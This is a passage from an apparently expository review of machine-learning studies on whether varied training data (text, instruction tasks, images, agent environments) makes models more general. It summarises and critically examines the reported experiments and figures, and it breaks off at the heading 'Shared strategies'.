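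Repeating only part of the training data can do more harm than repeating all of it. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Hernandez and others in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made the model significantly worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studied models of up to 344 million parameters, with repeated text making up a tenth of their training tokens, and concluded that such repetition can waste training compute.

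These experiments changed the amount of unique text but hardly changed its variety. A sample of 44 billion tokens from a large web crawl covers nearly the same subjects as a sample of 178 billion. The finding that four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text therefore doesn't imply that a developer could remove three-quarters of the subjects and repeat the rest with similar results.

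Muennighoff and colleagues also replaced part of a model's English training text with Python code, keeping the total at 84 billion tokens, and tested the model on 19 language tasks. Code could make up half of the data without lowering the average score, but beyond that the average fell quickly. Scores on two tasks, one of them a test of reasoning, jumped as soon as the data included any code. The model apparently learned something from code that helped it with English, but it still needed a good deal of English text.

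### Compute as a substitute for new text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They noted that the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by about 3%. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens, tiny by current standards, so that they could use far more compute per token than usual.

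With standard methods, extra compute soon stopped helping. Models that trained on the same text too many times, or had too many parameters, began to memorise it, and their loss on new text rose. The lowest loss these methods reached was 3.75.

Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls parameters towards zero during training. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models kept improving, and the researchers estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

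They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. This ensemble did better than a single model with the same total number of parameters. They estimated that the loss would fall to 3.17 if both the number of models and the size of each model grew without limit. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

The estimate of 5.17 relies on extrapolating to infinity twice, but Kim and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five models, with 1.4 billion parameters each, that was equivalent to 3.75 times as much text. This saves a lot of text but takes a great deal of compute. The ensemble had 35 parameters for each unique token of text, 700 times as many as under the Chinchilla ratio, and each model was trained on the text several times. Kim and colleagues found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves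 suggest that the savings would persist with more.

In another experiment, Llama 3.2 3B, a model that had already completed broad pretraining, was trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens. Part of the improvement came from better training settings rather than extra compute.

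These results weaken the argument that a fixed supply of text puts a hard limit on progress. They are less informative about variety, because the loss was measured on new text from the same web collection as the training text. Although an ensemble can extract more from each page, it can't learn much chemistry from a collection with no pages about chemistry.

### Broad and narrow text at equal compute

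More recent experiments give models the same compute and change the breadth of the text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) at Apple studied more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small amount of valuable text with plenty of ordinary text. When a model had limited German text and unlimited English text, it could usefully repeat the German 15 to 20 times, compared with about four times when all of its text repeats. The new English text seems to have kept the model from memorising the German.

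The researchers also tested how selective a developer should be when choosing web pages for training. A program scored pages for quality, and each model trained on a mix of unfiltered pages and either the top 1%, which came to 26 million tokens, or a broader selection. In short runs, the top 5% worked best. After about 5 billion training tokens, the top 10% did better. By 30 billion tokens, the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. If a tenth of a 30-billion-token run came from the top 1%, the model would read those pages about 115 times.

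The best selection therefore became broader with more compute, as one would expect if compute and new material complement each other. However, a looser filter increases both the breadth of subject and the number of unique pages, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which also studied German, favours a narrower selection. It compared models with 350 million parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of either broad web text or a smaller core of information-rich text. The core contained 28 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about 3.6 times. This result is largely consistent with the Apple results, since so few repetitions do very little harm and higher quality could easily make up for it.

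A French experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (Estève, Servan and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with the same compute on two sets of French texts of similar size, one selected by an algorithm to be varied and the other chosen at random. To test what the models had learned, the researchers trained only a small final layer for each test and left the rest of the network unchanged. On some tasks, the models trained on the more varied texts scored up to 10 percentage points higher. But with either selection method, the training set could be cut by up to 94% without reducing performance, so a random sample was often varied enough.

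*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports a more mixed result on a very small scale. The researchers trained models on 100,000 words of language from varying numbers of children. When the number of children doubled, the models predicted held-out text better by about 0.09 bits per word, but they did not clearly improve on grammar tests. The number of children was also a fairly poor measure of variety, accounting for 67% of the differences in prediction, compared with 93% for a measure based on word frequencies. Counting sources, as developers often do for larger models, may therefore miss much of the relevant variety in the data.

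### Instruction tasks

Instruction tuning lets researchers count the training tasks that use real language. After pretraining, they train a model further on examples that pair a written instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence, with a good response. In an early experiment, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) grouped tasks into clusters such as translation and summarisation, left one cluster out of training, and tested the model on it. Models did better on the omitted cluster when they had trained on more of the others.

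*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that instruction tuning improved performance on new kinds of task for models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. The original researchers suggested that the smaller models had used all their capacity to learn the training tasks.

Chung and colleagues assembled a much larger collection of 1,836 tasks for *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022). In a companion study, *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues trained five sizes of Google's T5 model on random selections of these tasks, from 8 up to the full set. They tested the models on a few tasks that were always included in training and on MMLU, which was never used in training.

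Performance on the familiar tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, as the additional tasks competed for the model's capacity. Larger models peaked later and declined less. On MMLU, every model except the smallest kept improving up to the full 1,836 tasks. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks, so going from 900 tasks to 1,800 helped about as much as going from 9 to 18.

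These results also show that small models can benefit from task variety after all, since the largest T5 model in the main experiments had only 3 billion parameters.

The task-count runs also included one larger version, but three of the five were below that size. Two of those three were still improving when trained on all 1,836 tasks.

Longpre and colleagues created new tasks with little effort by reversing old ones, for example by giving the model an answer and asking for the question. When they left these reversed tasks out, the 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. They also found that adding tasks from one source could stop helping after a point, and they warned against assuming that more than 1,800 tasks would bring further gains without attention to diversity and quality. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports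 that gains from adding tasks typically plateau.

Instruction collections have since become far larger. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses about 18 million instruction templates to turn ordinary documents into tasks. The number of different templates used grows as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents use only about 1.7 times as many templates. If other measures of variety grow as slowly, collecting more of the same kind of text is an inefficient way to increase variety.

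### CLIP and its training images

The clearest attempt to trace a model's robustness to its training data is in image recognition. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions. Most earlier image models were trained on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and their accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points when they were tested on ImageNetV2, a newer set of similar photographs. CLIP's accuracy fell by only about 6 points. CLIP also handled sketches, artistic versions of objects, and objects in unusual positions better than the earlier models did.

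In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of images, the choice of images, the use of captions in training, the wording of the labels in testing, and CLIP's training objective. They measured effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on the changed images than an ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the original ones. This prevents a model from appearing robust just because it is more accurate overall.

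To test the effect of captions, researchers found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on the photographs with these captions and others on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The two groups were equally robust, and neither was close to CLIP's robustness.

They then used a more varied set of 15 million photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the images and captions in the same way as CLIP. Another learned from the images alone, then from simple labels for about 11% of them. The first scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the changed images, while the second scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Both had much higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. Changing the training objective or the wording of the labels made little or no difference.

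Earlier studies had already ruled out the number of images as the cause of effective robustness. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowered a model's accuracy but did not change its effective robustness, so more images of the same kind improved a model overall without making it less sensitive to unfamiliar kinds of image.

Fang and colleagues concluded that more diverse training images were the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Their experiments support the view that the choice of images matters most, but they don't establish which feature of that choice is responsible. The Flickr photographs differ from ImageNet's in subject, style and how people selected them, and the researchers did not vary diversity on its own. The experiments also tested something narrower than generality, because the models only had to recognise familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar pictures, not perform a new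 kind of task.

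## Experiments on language-model agents with a fixed budget

Developers who train a language model to act, for instance to repair software or use websites, can measure variety more directly than those who train it on text, because they can count the environments, the tasks and the attempts at each task. With a fixed budget, they have to choose which of these to increase. He et al. compared all three in detail and found that adding environments helps most. Experiments with image-based environments have produced a very different result.

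### Environments, tasks and attempts

In He and colleagues' main experiment, the model Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. It was trained on synthetic problems and tested on competition problems. Each problem was a task, and the server that ran the code was the environment. The researchers generated many versions of this server. For example, one kept variables between calls, another discarded them, and a third cut off its output after 200 characters, so the model had to request the rest.

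He and colleagues converted each success rate p into a loss, L = −ln p. A success rate of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives zero. Leaving out a small term for the interaction between environments and tasks, their fitted formula is

L = L∞ + a/E^0.41 + b/T^0.26 + c/R^0.11.

E is the number of environments, T is the number of tasks, and R is the number of attempts at each task-environment pair. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data of all three kinds, and a, b and c set the sizes of the terms. The formula resembles the Chinchilla law, but it has a separate term for each kind of data instead of a single term for tokens.

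To find the exponents, the researchers increased one input at a time by a factor of 32 and kept the other two constant. They went from 8 to 256 environments, from 320 to 10,240 tasks, and from 1 to 32 attempts. They did three runs at each setting. The total amount of practice stayed the same when they varied environments or tasks, so an agent met each environment 32,000 times if it had 8 of them and 1,000 times if it had 256. Increasing the number of attempts also increased compute.

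Doubling the number of environments multiplies the environment term by 2^(−0.41), or about 0.75. The same calculation for all three inputs gives these results:

| Input doubled | Exponent | Reduction in that input's term |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts | 0.11 | 7% |

The exponents were in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of work that He and colleagues tried. The exponent for attempts ranked last even with extra compute, and it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 when the researchers equalised tokens or FLOP.

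The percentages in the table apply to separate terms of different sizes, so they don't show which doubling lowers the total loss most. The published constants are a = 3.39, b = 0.53 and c = 0.38. With 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and 8 attempts, the three terms are about 0.35, 0.05 and 0.30. Doubling the environments would then lower the loss by 0.086, doubling the tasks by 0.008, and doubling the attempts by 0.022. Doubling the attempts would help more than doubling the tasks despite the smaller exponent for attempts, but it would also double the compute.

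Calibration results from the same work fit the formula poorly. Before the main experiment, He and colleagues ran a calibration to choose values for the inputs they would hold constant. Increasing the number of environments eightfold, from 64 to 512, raised the success rate from 28.1% to 31.5%, whereas the formula predicts a rise to about 40%. Eightfold increases in tasks and attempts added 3.3 and 2.6 percentage points, so the three inputs had similar effects. He and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. They present the order of the exponents as their finding and treat the exact values as specific to their set-up, but even the order is barely visible in the calibration runs.

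### The ceiling on a fixed set of tasks

Making more attempts at the same tasks adds compute without adding variety. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on a fixed collection of problems, mostly in mathematics, and tested them on held-out problems from the same collection. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

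S = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

S is the score after training with compute C, S₀ is the score before training, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For example, suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, and B is 1. With compute M it scores 45%. Ten times as much compute brings it to 57%, and a hundred times as much to just under 60%. The second tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the first and adds less than three percentage points.

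Khatri and colleagues found that many changes to the training method affected how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling but barely moved the ceiling. Larger models and longer reasoning raised it, so the ceiling depends on more than the set of tasks. The curve is consistent with He and colleagues' small exponent for attempts, but it doesn't show how much a more varied set of problems would have raised the ceiling.

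### New worlds and new structures

He et al. call a different repository, website or app a new world, and they call a change to the tools or feedback within a world a new structure. All the environments in the mathematics experiment had the same world, a Python server, so the exponent of 0.41 measures only the effect of new structures.

The researchers trained each agent on 64 environments with the same amount of compute. Some agents trained on 64 variations of a single world, while others trained on fewer variations of each of several worlds. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed. The software tests used repositories that weren't in training, and the app tests required at least one unfamiliar app.

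| Worlds × structures per world | Software repositories | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 24.0 |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 28.5 |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 31.3 |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1 | 36.5 | Not tested |

Replacing variations with new worlds helped at every step. From these results, He and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structures, so doubling the number of worlds cuts the worlds term by about 26%, and doubling the number of structures cuts the structures term by about 18%. The exponent for structures is close to the one for tasks. In these kinds of work, new environments help more than new tasks mainly when the environments contain new worlds.

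The gains also shrank quickly. In software, going from one repository to two added 4.4 points, but going from four to eight added only 0.9. Each doubling halved the number of structures per world, which may have offset some of the benefit. The experiments covered at most 11 repositories, so they can't show whether adding more would still help at a thousand.

Changing only the contents of an environment, such as its random starting values, had little effect. The exponent was 0.07, lower than the exponent for extra attempts.

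New combinations of familiar features did seem to help. He and colleagues' generator chose among four modes of interaction, four families of tools, three output formats and eight sets of rules about errors and stored information, which allows

4 × 4 × 3 × 8 = 384 structures.

A pool of 16 environments included every option at least once, and agents trained on it reached a success rate of 27.8%. A pool of 48 included every pair of options and raised the rate to 31.6%. With 256 environments, it rose to 34.5%, even though the extra environments contained no new options or pairs. Once an agent has trained on all 384 structures, a developer has to invent new features or find new worlds to diversify training further.

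New tasks added almost nothing when there were few environments. An agent trained on only one server may learn habits that work only there, and more tasks on that server would reinforce those habits because none would penalise them. Cutting environments, tasks and attempts to a quarter of their usual fixed levels also lowered all three exponents, to 0.36, 0.22 and 0.10. The inputs are therefore partly complementary, so a ranking measured with plenty of all three may not hold for a developer who is short of one.

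### Dividing a budget

He and colleagues combined their exponents with estimates of compute use to work out how to divide a compute budget. When compute grows 32-fold, their method uses about 3.2 times as many environments, 2.5 times as many tasks, 1.6 times as many attempts per pairing and a model 2.5 times as large.

The researchers fitted the recipe to runs with up to eight times the base amount of compute, on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then tested it on a 14-billion-parameter model with 32 times the base compute, using 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts. The recipe predicted a success rate of 51.7%, and the agent reached 51.3%. With the same budget, a plan that treated all three kinds of data as a single quantity reached 47.3%, and a plan that spent nearly everything on attempts reached 42.9%. At up to four times the base compute, the three plans had performed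 within about one percentage point of each other.

The comparison with the attempts-only plan doesn't isolate variety, because that plan also keeps the model small. In He and colleagues' formula, model size adds a term of 0.85/N^0.30, where N is in billions of parameters. If the small model had 4 billion parameters, moving to 14 billion would lower the loss by

0.85 × (4^(−0.30) − 14^(−0.30)) ≈ 0.18.

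This would multiply the success rate by about 1.19, from 42.9% to 51%, so model size alone could account for nearly the whole gap.

The recipe's growth rates don't follow from the published equations either. To get the lowest loss for a given budget, a developer should divide it so that the last dollar spent on each input lowers the loss by the same amount. When an input has a small exponent, the benefit of adding more fades slowly, so its best amount grows faster as the budget increases. By this reasoning, attempts should grow fastest and environments slowest, which is the reverse of the recipe. The test still shows that one mixture did better than two others, but it gives little reason to extend the recipe to much larger budgets.

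The choice between buying more environments and more tasks also depends on price. He and colleagues put the cost of generating an environment at $4.10 and a task at $0.18. They conclude that tasks give better value per dollar when the alternative is only a new structure. But an exponent measures the effect of a doubling, and a small collection can be cheap to double. In the mathematics experiment, doubling the 256 environments would cost about $1,050, compared with about $1,840 for the 10,240 tasks.

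New worlds rank first as long as each costs less than roughly $40, including the cost of running it. He and colleagues think a repository with working tests could well cost more than that, and the market prices developers pay may differ greatly from these generation costs.

Generated data has limits too. He and colleagues estimated that when an agent trains on equal amounts of real and generated data, a generated environment is worth about 0.71 of a real one, a generated task 0.54 and a generated attempt 0.34. In their measurements, performance fell 5% below what the real data alone would achieve when there were about nine generated environments for every real one. For tasks the ratio was 3.4, and for attempts it was 1.4. Their explanation is that a generated environment is a program, so running it exposes many of its errors, whereas attempts produced by a model reproduce that model's mistakes.

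The main experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The 32-fold test needed 500 environments, but the generator could produce only 384 distinct structures, so the researchers reused 116 of them with different worlds. The stated base compute, 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, appears to be wrong. A 4-billion-parameter model that generated and learned from the reported numbers of tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 50 times as much. The discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons between runs with equal compute, but it makes the results hard to relate to other work.

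### Adding environments and data together

Other researchers have trained agents on far more environments, though usually without holding compute fixed. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 environments from real material on the web. For each theme, one AI agent gathered data and another wrote and tested tools for using it, producing 19,822 tools in total.

Agents were trained on growing numbers of these environments and tested on four kinds of task, including web search and airline bookings. Their average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 500 environments, and the score rose more slowly after that.

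This curve overstates the effect of variety. The score with no environments is that of the original Qwen3-8B, so the increase includes the benefit of receiving any agent training at all. That training consisted of imitating 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, then reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the amount of data or compute constant as they added environments. Half of the average gain came from a single test, web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

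Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, used a much smaller collection of 85 environments with 842 tools. They trained models on random selections of 50 and 75 environments as well as on the full set, and performance on a test of multi-step tool use improved each time. They used the same training procedure for each selection but don't state that the selections contained equal amounts of data.

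Xu and colleagues inferred diminishing returns because the improvement from 50 to 75 environments was larger than the one from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a steady power law would also produce a smaller gain in the second step. The curve therefore doesn't show that the agents were running out of new things to learn from added environments.

Their comparison with other collections is more informative. They tested Qwen3-8B after training on three different collections and averaged the results over four sets of tests:

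| Training collection | Environments | Training tasks | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 29.2 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 33.4 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 32.7 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 28.7 |

The largest collection of environments gave the lowest score, slightly below that of the untrained model. The number of environments is therefore a poor guide to the score when comparing collections built in different ways. The result doesn't show that extra environments are harmful, because the collections differ in quality, task design and training method.

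Developers can also increase variety by combining existing environments. The AllSpark Team did this in *CompoWorld* (2026), which contains 448 simulated services such as email, calendars and databases. In one type of workflow, an agent has to find overdue requests in a database, look up the correct response in a manual, and email the right managers and customers. The agent can fail even if it can use each service separately, because it has to carry information from one to the next.

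To create a task, a program picks several services and takes a random walk between them. At each step, the next service needs information from the previous one. At least one service must appear twice, because something the agent learned on the first visit has gone out of date. A coding agent then turns the walk into a realistic request and solves it to confirm that a solution exists. The library allows about 100,000 pairs of services and 15 million sets of three, so a fixed amount of software can support a huge number of workflows.

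The AllSpark Team trained the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 3,000 successful attempts, then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks. Its average score on eight tests rose by 9.17 percentage points, and its score on a test of automated office work rose from about 10% to 32%. As with *Agent-World*, the baseline is the model before this training, so the gain combines the effects of varied services, linked tasks and extra practice. The experiment by He and colleagues with combinations of server features is better evidence that recombining familiar parts can help, because it used equal compute.

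### Image-based environments

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* that adding environments could make an agent worse. They collected 200 environments that present information as images, including mazes, board games, sliding puzzles and graph problems. They set aside 30 and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that accepts images and text, on the rest.

With a fixed budget of 7,680 training examples, performance rose and fell unpredictably as the number of environments increased. But adding environments also leaves fewer examples for each one. An agent trained on 20 environments gets 384 examples from each, while one trained on 160 gets 48.

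Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 256 examples per environment, so the budget grew with the number of environments. Success on unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Success on familiar environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 and fell to 42.1% with 160. The agent trained on 160 environments had 2.7 times as many training examples as the one trained on 60, yet it did worse on both tests.

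The researchers attribute much of the decline to gradient conflict. A gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to improve performance. Two environments conflict if their gradients point in opposing directions. Researchers measure conflict with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

For example, suppose a model has only two parameters. Performance in environment A would improve fastest if training changed them by (1, 0), and performance in environment B if it changed them by (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between these changes is −0.6. Training on both adds them together to give (0.4, 0.8), which moves the model only 0.4 units in each environment's preferred direction instead of 1. Such conflicts are much easier to avoid in a model with billions of parameters, but they can still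 occur when two environments rely on the same parts of the network.

Zhu and colleagues made text and image versions of the same six puzzles to test whether images were responsible. They trained a separate model on each puzzle and another on all six. In text, the single-puzzle models averaged 70.4% and the mixed model 69.5%. With images, the averages were 48.4% and 43.2%. The image versions also had more strongly opposed gradients, though the puzzles' logic was the same.

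This comparison may partly reflect different amounts of practice. According to the paper's general settings, every run used the same total number of examples, so the mixed model would have had only a sixth as much practice on each puzzle as the specialist. Nearly half of the decline with images came from one small sudoku puzzle, where success fell from 72.9% to 59.1%. Training on one puzzle sometimes helped a great deal with another. For example, a model trained only on rotating grids of numbers improved from 18.8% to 45.8% at reading grids in a spiral, slightly better than a model trained on spirals.

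### Choosing 30 environments from 200

Zhu and colleagues then tried to select a smaller set of environments that would work well together. They collected 40 attempts at each environment, half from the small model and half from a stronger one. GPT-5 broke these attempts down into abilities, such as identifying a target's position or planning a path. The researchers merged similar descriptions into a list of 72 core abilities.

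Their program starts with an empty set and adds one environment at a time. It gives each candidate a score:

gain = new abilities covered − overlap with chosen environments − gradient conflict with chosen environments.

It adds the candidate with the highest score and repeats the process until the set covers every core ability, which took 30 environments. The next table compares this set with 30 random environments and with all 170 training environments, using the same budget of 7,680 examples for each set. The scores are for the 30 unseen environments, some of which require a single answer and others a series of actions.

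| Training environments | Single answer (%) | Series of actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Random 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Selected 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

When the program ignored gradient conflict, it chose 34 environments, and the agent's score for series of actions fell to 6.8%. The selected environments also worked better than random ones for a different model, InternVL3-8B, although the researchers had used Qwen3-VL-4B to choose them. The choice of environments therefore mattered more than their number. Selecting for different abilities also worked better than selecting for different written descriptions, which gave scores of 16.3% and 8.3%.

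These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier curve, where an agent trained on 60 environments reached 36.4% on unseen environments, far above either score for the selected 30. That agent had twice as many training examples, but Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the difference in scores is so large. They give no margins of error for either experiment. The decline from 60 to 160 environments is large enough to take seriously, but the peak might fall elsewhere in another set of training runs.

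### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Differences in how much the agents practiced explain some of the conflict with He and colleagues' results. Their agents made about 2 million attempts per run, while Zhu and colleagues' agents made about 123,000 under the fixed budget. With so few attempts, an agent trained on 160 environments may not learn any of them well.

A shortage of practice explains the decline less well when the budget grew with the number of environments. Each environment then contributed 256 examples, yet performance on familiar environments still fell, probably because training on the other environments interfered with what the agent had learned. Instruction tuning showed a similar decline on familiar tasks once training included more than about 200 tasks, but those models usually kept improving on the unfamiliar test.

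Images probably make the problem worse. When Zhu and colleagues gave an untrained model a written description of the important information in each image, its average success on single-answer environments rose from 13.5% to 31.7%. Without the description, the model often couldn't interpret the image well enough to start on the puzzle. Adding visual environments where every attempt fails can therefore waste much of a budget. The researchers also tried a curriculum that started with written help and gradually removed it. With the 30 selected environments, this raised the score on unseen environments that require a series of actions from 12.2% to 16.8%.

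Text-based agents may therefore tolerate a much larger mix of environments. *Agent-World*'s scores were still rising at almost 2,000 environments, although its compute was probably not constant. Zhu and colleagues compared text with images on only six puzzles. To settle the question, researchers would have to train agents on text and image versions of the same hundred or more environments, with equal practice on each.

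Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the exponents had the same order in a 4-billion-parameter model as in larger ones. Zhu and colleagues repeated their comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model, and training on the selected 30 environments again gave better results than training on all 170, by 23.2% to 19.6% for single answers and 17.0% to 12.5% for series of actions.

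The biggest difference may be what the researchers counted as an environment. He and colleagues' mathematics environments were versions of one Python server, so skills learned in one were probably useful in the others. A maze, a game of poker and a graph-colouring problem have much less in common. He and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each type of work, so their results don't show whether practice on software repositories would help or harm an agent that uses websites.

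## Experiments on transfer to untrained domains

An agent that practises on both shopping websites and household chores can improve at each without becoming more general, because what it learns from each may not transfer to other kinds of work. Researchers can tell whether it has become more general only by testing it on a kind of work left out of its training.

### Five environments for language-model agents

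In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a separate copy of a model in each of five text-based environments, then tested each copy in all five. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from the game Minecraft. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in BabyAI, it moves around a simple grid world. The table shows how many percentage points a 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost.

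| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Training raised the model's score by an average of 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the other four. The gains carried over far better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

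The largest gain in an environment the agent had not trained on came when it trained on SearchQA and was tested on WebShop. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and was better at picking out what it needed from a long page of results, a skill that both environments reward. ALFWorld was harder to transfer to, perhaps because it responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent new to the environment no hint about what to change.

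The biggest loss was on WebShop after training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute it to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, so that the agent comes to depend on the list and does badly without it. But a 3-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its WebShop score after training on BabyAI, from 15.3% to 28.4%. Whether training in one environment helps or harms performance in another therefore depends on the model as well as on the pair of environments.

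The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model in two environments, one after the other, and tested it in the remaining three. The results mostly followed the pattern in the table. An agent trained in TextCraft and then BabyAI scored 23.0% on WebShop, compared with 38.3% after TextCraft alone, so adding BabyAI made it less general. The order of training also mattered, as training on BabyAI before SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10.0 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order. Variety can't explain that difference, because both agents trained in the same two environments.

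Training in all five environments produced an agent that did well in all of them, and an agent that learned a new environment usually kept its skill in the old one. These results are useful to a developer who knows which kinds of work a model will do. They are evidence only about trained environments, because none was held out to test transfer.

### From code to mathematics

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, kept the number of training problems fixed and changed how many environments they came from. Another model generated problems for four environments:

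- In induction, the model writes a program that turns the given inputs into the given outputs.
- In abduction, it receives a program and an output and has to find an input that produces it.
- In deduction, it receives a program and an input and predicts the output.
- In fuzzing, it looks for a valid input that makes a program fail a test.

One copy of Qwen3-8B was trained on 20,000 induction problems and another on 5,000 problems from each environment. The second copy did better on two mathematics tests, MATH500 and AIME 2024, although this training included no mathematics for either copy. The second copy solved slightly fewer new programming problems on its first attempt but more within ten attempts.

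Adding more problems of a familiar kind helped much less. When Sancaktar and colleagues raised the number of real programming-contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000, performance still levelled off early. In another run, they added 20,000 induction problems to the 25,000 real ones without lengthening the training. Qwen3-8B got better at programming, but its mathematics scores stayed the same or fell slightly.

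This is good evidence that the kind of problem matters for transfer. It is weaker evidence for variety itself, because the researchers compared the mixture only with induction. Deduction, which means working out what a program will output, is much closer to calculation than induction, which means writing the program. A model trained on 20,000 deduction problems might have done just as well at mathematics as the one trained on the mixture.

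### From mathematics to other subjects

Ziheng Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested transfer in the other direction and on a wider range of subjects. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Each run had 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step. Both copies therefore made about 1.6 million attempts, and the coding problems replaced some of the second copy's mathematics practice. The table gives scores on seven of the 18 tests.

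| Test | Before RL (%) | Mathematics (%) | Mathematics and code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| CoQA (conversational questions about a text) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 |
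| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 |

Eleven of the 18 tests involved neither mathematics nor code. Both training runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code, raised scores on the same six of these tests and lowered them on the same five. The average rose from 43.0% to 46.6% with mathematics alone and to 49.3% with both. The mathematics-only gain came entirely from CoQA. Without that test, the average fell from 46.1% to 45.9% with mathematics alone and rose to 48.1% with both.

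Training on the mixture gave better results than training on mathematics alone on eight of the eleven benchmarks, which suggests that variety helped. But the mixture also led by 13 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, despite including less mathematics training. The coding problems may simply have been better training material. The grader gave code partial credit based on how many of ten test cases it passed, whereas it marked mathematics answers only right or wrong. With partial credit, scores differ more between attempts, and the training program learns from those differences.

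The base model mattered at least as much as the mixture. After the same mathematics training, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT scored lower on nine of the eleven tests, including planning and advanced science, where Qwen had improved.

### Shared strategies

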